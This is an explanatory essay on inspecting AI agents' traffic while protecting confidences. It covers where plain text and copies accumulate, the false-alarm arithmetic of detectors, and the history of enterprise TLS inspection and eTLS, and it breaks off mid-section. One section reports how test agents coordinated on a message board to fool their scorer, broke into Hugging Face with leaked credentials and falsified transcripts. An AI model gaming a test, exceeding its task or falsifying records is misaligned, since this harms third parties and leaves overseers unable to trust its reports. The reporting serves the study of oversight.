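# Inspecting AI agents' communications while keeping users' and third parties' confidences

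## What does an AI agent's traffic contain, and who can read it?

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, online services or other agents, with an AI model choosing each step. Its traffic is everything it sends or receives: prompts (the instructions and material that go into the model), the model's outputs, calls to tools and their results, and messages to other agents. Inspecting that traffic means reading its content, either with software or by having a person read it, live or afterwards. Metadata is information about an exchange, such as its sender, recipient, time and size, and usually reveals less than the content.

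Companies inspect their agents' traffic to catch misuse, stolen credentials and agents that stray from their task. The provider (the company that runs the AI model) has its own rules to enforce, and governments want access for investigations. Data-protection law, interception law and the secrecy duties of lawyers, doctors and some other professions limit who may read the traffic and how long anyone may keep it. These demands and limits are hard to reconcile, partly because an agent's traffic usually concerns people besides the one who set the task.

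### What one task sends

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the software developer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model only produces text, so a surrounding program, the runtime, carries out actions such as opening a file or sending an email. The runtime first sends the model a list of messages containing the system prompt and the user's request. The system prompt includes standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and whatever the agent has stored about the user. If the model replies with a tool call, the runtime runs the tool, adds the result to the list and sends the list back. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches a set number of steps.

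Users typically see little besides the final answer. Pirch and colleagues point out that the intermediate messages can contain sensitive data that nobody meant to display. They also examined four widely used agents, including the open-source OpenClaw, and found that all four mix trusted and untrusted material in one shared context, so anyone who can read that context can read all of it.

The list is also sent more than once. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide to the interface through which programs reach the company's Claude models, describes sending the full conversation with every request as the default. Once a document enters the conversation, the provider therefore receives it again with each later request. If a letter first appears in the second of forty requests, the provider receives it 39 times. Anthropic is testing an alternative, message threads, in which its servers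 hold the conversation and the runtime sends only what is new. This reduces the repetition but requires Anthropic to keep the conversation between requests. It deletes a thread within an hour of its last use.

An invented law firm makes this concrete. The firm acts for a client in an injury claim, and the client has forwarded an email thread that includes a medical letter about a witness, partly in Portuguese. A lawyer asks the firm's agent to summarise the thread, compare it with the firm's earlier work and get the Portuguese passage translated. The agent makes four requests to the model:

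1. The runtime sends the lawyer's instruction. The model replies with a call to the email tool.
2. The runtime fetches the thread, letter included, and sends everything so far. The model replies with a search query for the firm's files, containing the witness's name and injury.
3. The search returns extracts, some of them from other clients' cases. The runtime sends the instruction, the thread, the letter and the extracts. The model picks out the Portuguese passage, and the runtime passes it to a translation agent that another company runs.
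4. The translation comes back, and the runtime sends the whole pile again with the translation on top. The model writes the summary.

The lawyer reads one page. The provider has received the complete letter three times.

### Why encryption does not settle the matter

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most internet connections, protects this traffic on the network. Two computers begin a connection with a handshake, in which they agree on secret keys and the server proves its identity, usually with a certificate. They then encrypt everything they exchange. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla), the current standard, is designed to keep the data visible only to the two endpoints, even if an attacker controls the whole network between them. TLS does not hide the length of the data, although the endpoints can pad it. The law firm's internet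 company can therefore see that a laptop sent a large message to an AI provider at ten past nine, but it cannot see the witness's diagnosis.

TLS protects data in transit, but each endpoint holds the keys and has to decrypt the data before an ordinary program can use it. An agent's task involves several separate connections to the provider, tools and other agents, and the data is in plain text again at the end of each one. An endpoint may belong to a company other than the one the user had in mind. For requests to its US and EU regional addresses, for example, OpenAI uses Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, to decrypt the traffic within the region.

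### Where the plain text appears

**The user's device.** The runtime, which handles the whole message list, often sits on the user's own machine. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stores session transcripts there in plain text, for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. Any file contents, command output or pasted text that passes through a tool goes into the transcript, according to Anthropic's guide to the program's files. If the law firm's agent works the same way, the witness's letter is now in a folder on the lawyer's laptop, outside the firm's document system and any access rules set there. The lawyer, the firm's IT staff and any thief who gets into the account can read it.

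**The deployer's gateway.** The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work, here the law firm. Many deployers route their agents' traffic through a gateway, a server that controls and records it. The agent's TLS connection ends at the gateway, which opens a second one to the provider, so the gateway routinely handles plain text. (TLS inspection gets a similar view by decrypting a connection partway along and encrypting it again.) Cloudflare sells a gateway that logs requests by default, and each log can include the prompt and response as well as the time, cost and model, according to Cloudflare's *Logging*. Cloudflare's *Log AI Gateway request metadata without storing payloads* (March 2026) announced that deployers can keep the metadata and drop the content by adding a line to the request. This setting covers only what the gateway itself stores, not what a separate export function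 sends elsewhere, which an administrator could easily miss.

The provider sees what the gateway sees, because each request carries the tool results that came before it. *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan's 2024 essay for the research organisation GovAI, argues that the companies that run agents for users are useful points of oversight because they tend to have access to all of an agent's inputs and outputs. Chan notes that companies may leave this access unused out of concern for privacy. They still store data, though. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it is reasonably necessary to protect from harm. Some of its services for building agents also keep the state of a task until the customer deletes it. A deployer that runs a model on its own hardware keeps the traffic from the provider,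 but loses any oversight the provider would have exercised.

**Tools and other agents** are designed to receive much less. One principle of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI applications to tools, is that a tool's server should receive only the context it needs, while the full conversation stays with the application that hosts the agent. In the example, the file-search tool gets a short query, but that query still contains a witness's name next to an injury. If an outside company runs the tool, the query falls under that company's retention policy.

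The translation agent raises a different difficulty, because Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google released in 2025 for delegating work between agents, treats the receiving agent as opaque. Ghumare's (2026) developer guide, *A2A v1.0*, explains that the sender gets a description of the agent, a task number and the states the task passes through, but cannot see the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The law firm therefore cannot tell from the protocol whether the translation agent passed the text to a model provider of its own, or how many logs at the other end contain it.

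**The telemetry service.** Many developers send a record of each task, called a trace, to a monitoring service so they can find out why an agent failed. A detailed trace can hold more information than any other document in the system. In *AgentTrace*, AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026) describe a logging tool that captures raw prompts, outputs, the model's written reasoning, tool calls, web addresses and database queries, without changes to the agent's code. They argue that failures can emerge from an agent's chain of reasoning even when no single input looks wrong, and that filters on inputs alone will miss these failures.

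OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a widely used open standard for such records, takes the opposite default. It recommends recording details such as the model's name and the amount of text processed, but leaving out instructions, inputs and outputs unless the developer opts in. For live systems with sensitive data, it suggests storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the trace. Both positions are reasonable, since recording content creates another copy of the case file but is often needed to explain what went wrong.

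### Counting the copies

The count below leaves out the original email and any backups. It uses the default settings of the products above as a guide and assumes that the gateway and the provider each keep one record per request.

| Where | What arrives | Stored copies of the whole letter | Whose confidences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's laptop | The whole task | 1 | Client, witness, other clients, firm |
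| Firm's gateway | Every request and reply | 3 | The same |
| Provider | Every request and reply | Up to 3 | The same |
| File-search tool | A query with a name and an injury | 0 | Witness |
| Translation agent | One passage of the letter | 0, but at least one copy of the passage | Witness |
| Telemetry service | Metadata; full content if the firm opts in | 0, or 4 with content | None or little by default; all of them with content |

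A task that took perhaps a minute produces up to seven complete copies of the letter, or up to eleven if the firm has set its traces to record content. The fourth of those telemetry copies comes from the record of the email tool's result. In the copies from the second request, the letter appears alongside the client's correspondence and details of the witness's health. From the third request on, the copies also include extracts from other clients' cases, because the search happened to return them. A person checking one of these log entries for a leaked password would see all of this. The translation agent holds less text than any other outside party that handles the letter, and that text concerns only the witness.

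### Three kinds of confidence

People who discuss these records tend to call everything in them "private", a word that covers at least three different claims, each protecting different people.

Privacy belongs to the person the information describes, no matter who holds it, so the witness has a privacy interest in all eleven copies. Contractual confidentiality comes from a promise, and generally only the parties to the promise can rely on it. The firm's agreement with its provider may forbid the provider from training models on the firm's data or showing it to others, but the witness never signed it and will usually have no say in how the two companies enforce or amend it. Professional secrecy is a duty that comes with an occupation, such as the duty a lawyer owes to a client or a doctor to a patient.

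The medical letter falls under all three, but not all for the same person's benefit. The doctor who wrote it owed secrecy to the witness. The law firm that received it must also keep it secret, but chiefly for the client's sake. If the client agrees that the firm may use an AI agent and accepts the provider's logs, that may well satisfy the firm's duty to the client, but it doesn't protect the witness's privacy.

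The witness is a third party, someone who is neither the agent's user nor its deployer but whose information passes through it. Third parties are the hardest case because every control described so far belongs to somebody else. The lawyer can have the transcript on the laptop deleted sooner. The firm can drop content at its gateway, keep it out of its traces and apply to the provider for zero data retention (ZDR), a commitment not to store prompts and outputs after processing a request, subject to stated exceptions. If the firm does all of this and its provider agrees, the number of stored copies of the letter falls from eleven to one. The witness did not choose the agent, cannot switch off the logging, and may have handed over the letter before the firm had an agent.

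Even users who have the controls struggle with them. *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, describes the field as "a mess of acronyms and data flows" and tells readers to audit their add-ons and linked services regularly, but a witness has none to audit.

The same problem arises between friends. Nabil Benamar, a professor at Moulay Ismail University of Meknès, pointed out in *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy* (CircleID, November 2026) that an agent on the recipient's phone can read a message after the phone decrypts it, and that the sender has no way to know. Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, wants operating systems to let each app's developer refuse such access. That would help people who write to each other through Signal, but not a witness whose letter arrives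 as an email attachment.

Third parties, too, may be better off if some records are kept. Chan argued that logs of an agent's tool use could help identify its effects on third parties, and that harmful behaviour may only be recognisable long after it happens. If the translation company leaks the passage, the firm's log may be the only evidence of where the witness's diagnosis went. Chan suggested recording less detail in such cases, since it may be enough to know that an agent used a certain tool, without the exact inputs and outputs. In the witness's case, an entry with the translation agent's name and the time would show where to start asking, without storing her diagnosis again.

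## What does inspection catch, and how many innocent exchanges does it expose?

Metadata such as a company's name and a time may be enough to trace a leaked letter, but some kinds of misuse leave nothing unusual there. Such misuse is the main reason to read content, and a strong one. But when harmful exchanges are rare, most of the exchanges that even a very good detector flags are innocent.

### Attacks spread over several conversations

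Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described one such attack to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or about what security tools can detect. Programmers ask the first question to fix the weakness, and IT staff have everyday reasons to ask the second, but together the two could be preparation for a break-in. The metadata would show two conversations of ordinary length from one customer.

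OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists related cases in which people keep testing a model's safeguards, coordinate across accounts, or pass off an attack as routine research. Agents can also go wrong without an attacker. If an agent carries on after a user tells it to stop, its later actions may look normal to anyone who hasn't read that instruction.

An inspector that checks one exchange at a time cannot connect Houze's two questions, so it needs some record of earlier exchanges. Nobody can tell from the first question whether the second will follow, so the record has to include innocent customers too. If the attacker uses accounts at several companies, a check inside any one of them will miss the connection, which is a reason for the provider to do the checking.

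This argument is sound, but it leaves open how much the inspector has to keep. A short label such as "asked about flaws in this program" might sometimes be enough, although software would still have to read the conversation to write it. The argument also leaves open how often such attacks happen, and OpenAI's announcement gives no figures. Anthropic, which requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models, wrote that it expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, but considered it essential against attacks that "span multiple requests". Anthropic probably believes in the threat if it accepts that risk, but that doesn't tell us how many attacks the logs have caught.

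A consultant hired to test the company's defences could also ask Houze's two questions. OpenAI argues that wider context helps distinguish legitimate work from misuse, and here an earlier message about the consultant's contract would do that. But the reviewer would have to read about a client's security problems to clear this innocent person.

### Stolen credentials

A credential, such as a password or an access key, lets whoever holds it act as its owner. When a thief uses a valid key, the service may record only a normal login. The content of an agent's traffic can show where the agent got the key, and whether its task gave it any reason to use one.

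The best-documented example comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset on 10 July and posted them where other agents could read them. The agents reached Hugging Face's production systems the next day. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about replacing exposed credentials. Somebody reading the posts as they appeared could have warned the users ten days earlier, and might have made the break-in harder. In this case, inspection would have protected third parties who took no part in the exchange.

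The example is weaker than it looks because the credentials were already public. Hugging Face or the owners could have found them by searching public pages, without reading any agent's traffic. Inspection is easier to justify when a key has leaked only into private traffic, where its owner cannot look for it.

### What the Hugging Face records revealed

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their makers, worked at OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

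OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that could not be solved as intended, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that would score them. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how that program worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents often described the attack in their reasoning as outside their task, but they joined it anyway. The attack was also pointless, because they already had a way to produce passing answers and the extra check they were trying to fool did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test.

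Metadata could have shown that many agents were writing to the same place and that some were contacting Hugging Face, but not why. An investigator with only metadata would probably have suspected an attempt to steal answers, and might have recommended guarding the answers better. The content pointed to a more direct remedy, which was to give agents an acceptable way to abandon a hopeless task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved.

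Reading the messages explained the break-in, but OpenAI discovered it through an alert about unusual use of credentials on 19 July, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face had ended. There had been two earlier alerts. The first, on 27 June, was about unusual network activity and led on-call staff to an earlier version of the message board, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. The second came on 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage. The leaders handling it did not recognise the significance of the messages, and testing resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board in late May. More content in the logs would not have helped unless somebody understood it and had the authority to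 stop the test.

Live inspection might have done better. OpenAI maintains that the guardrails in its public products, which it had left out of the test, would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but METR did not test the claim, since its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. The company's later review of the agents' reasoning is harder to draw conclusions from, because OpenAI used what it learned from its investigation to improve the monitor for exactly this behaviour.

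OpenAI held all the records. It chose the dates METR could investigate, supplied the data on request, and could remove non-public information from the published report. It also limited METR to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR also had some ways to check the data it received. The first set held about 285 transcripts, and OpenAI supplied a much larger set after METR pointed out gaps. METR then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript behind each, and estimated that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

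The transcripts were not wholly reliable, because the agents had falsified entries in about 7% of them. Every case METR found was a small and obvious test, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. The model made errors that went unnoticed for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively.

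Reading these records also exposed some confidences, because the agents had posted on the board private database records and code stolen from Hugging Face.

### Inspection that protects the user

In the cases so far, the inspector is a company looking for wrongdoing. A user can also inspect an agent's traffic to check whether the agent is giving away secrets. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) describes a tool that does this on the user's device by comparing the agent's handling of data with the privacy policy that is supposed to govern it.

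The first step happens once for each policy. Several language models read the published policy separately, and the tool combines their answers by majority vote into a table that a computer can check. For each type of data, the table lists the conditions for collecting it, the permitted uses, the outside parties who may receive it and how long the company may keep it. The models need only the policy for this step, not the user's files.

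While the agent works, a program on the device scans incoming and outgoing data for sensitive items such as identity numbers. AudAgent compares each item with the table, using a map of related terms so a rule about a broad category also applies to the specific items within it. A browser page displays the data flow and marks possible violations as they occur. Zheng and colleagues argue that a log read afterwards is not enough, because users need the chance to intervene.

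AudAgent was tested on agents built with common software frameworks. Many privacy policies had no explicit safeguard for highly sensitive data such as US Social Security numbers. Many agents, including some running on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models, did not refuse to process such data through third-party tools. AudAgent could block these operations even where the policy allowed them.

In the law firm's case, a tool like this could warn the lawyer before the witness's details went to the translation agent. It would probably recognise an identity number more reliably than a diagnosis in a Portuguese letter, because the number has a fixed format. It cannot monitor what the translation company does with the text afterwards. Zheng and colleagues assume that outside services follow the agreed protocol but may pry into the data they receive.

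Still, this kind of inspection doesn't require anyone new to read the data. When AudAgent raises a false alarm, the user briefly looks at data that was already on the device, whereas an employee who checks a false alarm from a provider's detector is a stranger reading a confidential exchange.

### How many flagged exchanges are innocent?

Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 10 are harmful. Its detector catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. These figures are invented, and the accuracy is generous for a detector that has to judge people's intentions.

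The detector flags 9.9 of the 10 harmful exchanges on average. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 innocent ones, which is about 1,000. Of roughly 1,010 flagged exchanges, about 99% are therefore innocent. More generally, if p is the share of exchanges that are harmful, s the share of harmful exchanges the detector catches, and f the share of innocent exchanges it wrongly flags, then:

innocent share of flags = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + sp]

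When p, the share of exchanges that are harmful, is tiny, even a small error rate on innocent exchanges produces far more false alerts than true ones. Catching every harmful exchange would hardly change this, since it would add only a tenth of a true alert on average.

If p changes so that 1,000 of the million exchanges are harmful, the same detector flags 990 of them and 999 innocent ones, so about half of its flags are correct. This dependence on p is one reason success in an investigation like METR's may not carry over to everyday traffic. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the message board made up at least one in a hundred, and METR's transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the board. Harmful exchanges are presumably much rarer among a provider's ordinary customers.

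A second automated check can reduce the number of exchanges that people read. Suppose it examines only the flagged exchanges, confirms 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the innocent ones.

| Assumptions | Harmful exchanges flagged | Innocent exchanges flagged | Innocent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful, one check | 9.9 | 1,000 | 99% |
| 1,000 harmful, one check | 990 | 999 | 50% |
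| 10 harmful, two checks | 9.4 | 50 | 84% |

With the second check, employees read about 59 exchanges instead of 1,010, and the provider misses an average of 0.5 more harmful exchanges. Most of the exchanges employees read are still innocent. The improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If both use similar models, the second may well repeat the first one's mistakes. If it repeated half of the first one's false alarms, employees would still read at least 500 innocent exchanges.

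Agents make the count harder to interpret, because one task produces many exchanges. If an innocent task involved forty requests, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, the task would have about a 4% chance of at least one. In practice the false flags would cluster, because a letter that triggers the detector may do so every time the runtime resends it.

A flagged exchange can also concern many people, as the law firm's last request did. If each false flag exposed information about four people, 1,000 false flags would expose information about 4,000 people. Checking for attacks across conversations could increase or reduce this exposure. The added context might clear some exchanges before anyone reads them, but to review the rest, the reviewer may have to open the surrounding conversations too.

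Accuracy may also become harder to maintain. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening.

### Why effectiveness affects the justification

Reading someone's confidential exchange does them some wrong, even if the reader is careful and tells nobody. Preventing harm can justify the intrusion, but if the reading prevents none, it is unjustified, however serious the threat. European law requires something similar through its test of necessity.

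In the example with one check, employees read about 100 innocent exchanges for every harmful one they find. With two checks, they read about five. To prevent the harm, employees must also act in time. If they do so for only half of the true alerts, they read about 200 innocent exchanges for each harm prevented with one check, and about 11 with two. A provider could therefore make inspection easier to justify by responding faster, without changing the detector.

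Public descriptions of agent systems suggest that stopping agents and correcting their actions get less attention than monitoring them. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 documents, 46 of them research papers. Thirty-seven clearly showed monitoring records. Only six clearly showed where a person or rule could halt the agent, two showed how to recover from a wrong action, and one showed how people could challenge it. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, and companies may have controls they don't publish, so these counts don't measure how common the controls are. The counts do support their warning that the ability to observe an agent can become a substitute for accountability. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff were able to observe the agent, but the test continued.

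Inspection should also be compared with the next best measure, not with doing nothing. If searching public pages would have found the exposed Hugging Face credentials, the benefit of reading private traffic is limited to what that search would have missed. Attackers also have alternatives to inspected models. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. An attacker who runs such a model on private hardware avoids the provider's inspection, while ordinary customers remain subject to it.

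It is harder to agree on who counts as exposed. The calculation above counts only the exchanges that a person reads, but software scans all 1,000,000. The second check is a large improvement if an intrusion begins when a person learns a secret. But some people may object to the scanning itself, perhaps because people write less freely when they know a machine is checking. They would count 1,000,000 intrusions with or without the second check, so for them better filtering reduces only part of the wrong.

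How much exposure is acceptable also depends on how serious the harm is. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Many people would accept strangers reading 100 innocent exchanges to prevent an attack like that, but far fewer would accept it to catch one customer breaking a minor rule in the provider's terms of use, even with the same detector and error rates.

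## What did the dispute over TLS inspection in companies show?

Companies were trading confidentiality for security long before they had AI agents. Many decrypt their employees' web traffic to look for malicious software and leaking data, and some of that traffic concerns employees' finances or health. Researchers have measured how this affects the connections' security. Banks and internet engineers also argued for years over a related data-centre practice that a new version of TLS was about to end.

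### How a company reads encrypted web traffic

A website's certificate states which key belongs to the site. It carries the signature of a certificate authority, an organisation that checks such claims, and every device keeps a list of the authorities whose signatures it accepts. TLS inspection works by adding the company to that list:

1. The IT department installs the company's own root certificate on each device. The device will now accept a certificate for any website if the company has signed it.
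2. An employee opens a bank's website. A proxy, here a server at the edge of the company's network, catches the connection and answers in the bank's place.
3. The proxy forges a certificate in the bank's name and signs it with the company's key. The browser accepts it without a warning.
4. The proxy opens a second TLS connection, to the real bank.
5. The proxy decrypts whatever arrives on one connection, scans the plain text, and encrypts it again for the other.

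Few employees will notice the inspection, since they would have to open the certificate and read who signed it. Certificate pinning, which makes a program accept only particular keys for a particular site, doesn't prevent the inspection. Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, explain that Chrome, Firefox and Safari skipped the pinning check when an administrator had installed the root certificate.

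Inspection also moves a safety check from the browser to the proxy. When an employee visits a bank's site, the browser can examine only the proxy's forged certificate, so the proxy has to examine the bank's real one. If the proxy wrongly accepts an impostor's certificate, it will forge one the browser trusts, and the employee will type a password into a fake bank site without seeing a warning.

### What inspection did to the connections

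To find out how often this goes wrong, Durumeric and colleagues used a trace that proxies leave. Each web request includes the browser's name, which the proxy usually passes along. But the proxy's own software determines the list of TLS features in the opening message of the handshake. If the request names Firefox and the list includes features that Firefox has never had, something has intercepted the connection.

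They applied this test to 7.75 billion handshakes they collected in 2015 and 2016 at Firefox's update servers, a set of popular shopping sites and Cloudflare's network. They graded each intercepted connection from A, as good as a modern browser's, to F, meaning an attacker on the network could decrypt it. They measured the change in security by comparing this grade with the one the browser would have earned without interception.

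| Where | Connections intercepted | Of these, less secure than without interception | Of these, severely broken (grade F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% |
| Shopping sites | 6.2% | 26.5% | 17.7% |
| Cloudflare, US networks | 10.9% | 45.3% | 16.0% |

The paper's introduction gives higher figures for the loss of security (97%, 32% and 54%), but its detailed breakdown of grades adds up to the lower ones. The interception rates were more than ten times earlier estimates. The Cloudflare rate is the least certain, because bots often pretend to be browsers. It was 31% before the researchers filtered out suspicious traffic and restricted the count to large US networks.

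Antivirus programs, rather than employers, did much of this interception. On the shopping sites, they accounted for 58% of the intercepted connections that the researchers could attribute, while corporate proxies accounted for 35%. But corporate interception weakened security more. Among connections that had passed through a network device, 62.3% became less secure and 58.1% were severely broken. Inspection improved 0.9% of them, mostly by giving old browsers a newer handshake.

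The researchers also tested twelve inspection devices from well-known manufacturers. With default settings, eleven weakened connections, and five introduced severe flaws. Three of the twelve did not check certificates properly, so they could accept a fake bank website. The one device that did not weaken connections copied the browser's own choice of encryption methods, which shows that the harm was avoidable. A patient administrator could have made many of the others safer, but the settings were confusing, and the measured traffic suggests that few administrators had done so.

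These percentages are a decade old and predate TLS 1.3, so they don't describe today's products. But the reason behind them remains. Browser makers fix weaknesses quickly and for everyone, and a company that routes its traffic through an inspection proxy gives up those fixes and relies on the proxy's manufacturer instead.

A well-built proxy would still be an attractive target. In November 2019 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published advice on managing the risks of TLS inspection. *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, encouraged administrators to apply it. The NSA warned that an attacker can concentrate on the one device where the traffic is in plain text, instead of breaking into every place that stores the data. Anyone who gains control of the company's signing key can impersonate any website to its employees, and the device's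 administrators can abuse their own access. The NSA did not tell companies to stop inspecting traffic, but it advised them to decrypt it only once on its way through the network, because a second proxy brings the same risks again.

### Why forward secrecy ended passive decryption

Banks could read the traffic between their own servers more easily because they owned the servers' keys and didn't need to forge certificates.

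In RSA key exchange, an older form of the TLS handshake, the client chooses a secret, encrypts it with the server's public key and sends it to the server. Anyone with the server's private key can recover that secret and decrypt the whole session. Banks therefore put copies of their private keys on monitoring devices, which decrypted a copy of the traffic. Engineers call this passive decryption because the device isn't in the path of the connection and cannot slow it down or break it. However, Souppaya, Barker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* that such a key decrypts past, present and future traffic for as long as it is in use. A thief who steals the key can do the same, even with traffic recorded years before the theft.

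TLS 1.3 dropped RSA key exchange in favour of fresh Diffie-Hellman keys. Both sides know a prime number p and a number g. The client picks a secret number a and sends the remainder when g^a is divided by p. The server picks a secret number b and sends the remainder for g^b. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and takes the remainder again. Both get the remainder for g^(ab), from which they derive the session's keys.

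In a small example, p = 23 and g = 5. A client with a = 3 sends 10, a server with b = 7 sends 17, and both calculate 14. An eavesdropper sees only the 10 and the 17. In practice, the numbers are so large that nobody knows a feasible way for an ordinary computer to calculate the shared number from the two that were sent.

The server now uses its long-term key only to sign the exchange, which proves its identity. Once both sides have discarded a, b and the session's keys, someone who steals the long-term key cannot decrypt an old recording. This property is called forward secrecy. The bank's monitoring device, which holds the same long-term key, cannot decrypt the recording either.

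### What the banks asked for

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops TLS, does much of its work on open mailing lists. Members of BITS, the technology policy division of a trade association for large US financial companies, used passive decryption to detect intruders, malicious software and fraud, and to trace faults through long chains of servers. In September 2016, BITS asked the group working on TLS 1.3 to delay the standard until banks had a workable replacement for passive decryption.

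Financial companies are also legally required to keep records of what certain employees write. One list member suggested that the threat of dismissal would stop employees from evading a monitor on their own computers. Kennedy (2016), who had written the request for BITS, replied that a company can fire such an employee and still be liable for the missing record.

The cryptographer Kenny Paterson (2016) said no to the banks' request because "We're trying to build a more secure internet." He added that they were late, since the standard was in its fifteenth draft and RSA key exchange had disappeared about a dozen drafts earlier.

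*Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.3* (Green, Droms and colleagues, July 2017) proposed a way around the problem. The server would use the same secret b for every connection and give a copy to the monitoring device. In the toy example, a device that knows b = 7 and sees the client's 10 can calculate 14. Clients would need no changes. Companies would use the method only inside their own networks, and connections across the public internet would still use fresh keys.

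The proposal acknowledges that it would deliberately weaken some security properties. It also explains why data-centre operators disliked the alternatives. Exporting session keys would require a large company to manage billions of them. Putting a proxy at every point of interest would add expense, delay and new points of failure. Application logs contain only what a programmer thought to record, and nobody can predict which details will be needed to diagnose a future fault.

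### Why the IETF refused

The EFF campaigned against the idea, arguing that a weakness made for data centres would spread beyond them. Public web servers might adopt it on purpose or by accident, and the connection would look like ordinary TLS 1.3 to visitors. The EFF also thought the banks were solving the wrong problem, because a company that controls a server can log the data there after decryption and leave out passwords and other things that no log should contain.

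Large technology companies showed little interest in the idea either. CyberScoop reported that industry groups with members such as Microsoft, Facebook and Google had turned the banks down, telling them they could build a decryption device themselves. *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter* (Housley and Droms, 2018) proposed a milder version that required the client to agree to the decryption during the handshake, but it also failed to win support. In an email thread headed *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management*, one participant recalled that the IETF had considered the matter for more than a year and found "no consensus to even start such work."

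I̶n̶ the banks' favour, server logs are a weaker substitute than the EFF made them sound.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law notes, in a paper on its September 2019 workshop, that intruders have become very good at deleting or altering logs, and that some devices cannot run monitoring software. Recorded network traffic is harder for an intruder to reach. But the banks were asking the IETF, a standards body, to weaken a protocol that everyone uses. The IETF had the better case on that point, because most of the benefit would go to the banks and part of the risk to people who had never heard of the proposal.

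Neither side had much evidence for its main claim. The Center's paper lists as open research questions how many recent breaches came from attackers decrypting captured traffic, and how often network managers use TLS inspection to detect attacks. Three years into the dispute, nobody had published a good answer to either question.

### What ETSI published instead

ETSI, a European standards body, took up the banks' proposal and released "Enterprise TLS", or eTLS, in late 2018. It uses the TLS 1.3 handshake, except that the server reuses its Diffie-Hellman key and its certificate carries a notice of the reuse. ETSI (2018) argued that operators needed eTLS to meet their legal duties, and that without it they would fall back on older, less secure protocols. The notice was supposed to let users see who had access to their data.

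When Gillmor proposed that clients should refuse to connect to servers with static keys, Popov (2018) pointed out that the ETSI text lets an operator omit the notice "in some essential circumstances." An operator whose customers could no longer connect might well use that exception.

The IETF's security directors also protested. In their letter (IETF, 2018), they objected mainly to the name eTLS, because people would mistake the protocol for a kind of TLS. They also stated that a static key violates the assumptions behind TLS 1.3. ETSI renamed its protocol Enterprise Transport Security.

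In its justification, ETSI described passive decryption as suited to cases where one organisation controls both ends of a connection "and by inference the data being exchanged." That inference is wrong, and the error matters for agents. Owning the equipment lets an organisation read the traffic but doesn't determine who has a claim to its secrecy. A bank may own both servers, but the payments passing between them concern its customers, just as the law firm's laptop and gateway both carry the witness's medical letter.

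### NIST's three methods

Companies are losing the fallback that ETSI worried about, which was staying on TLS 1.2. An IETF draft (Aviram, 2025) deprecates RSA key exchange in that version too. Companies also have a new reason to move to TLS 1.3, because the algorithms meant to resist quantum computers come with it.

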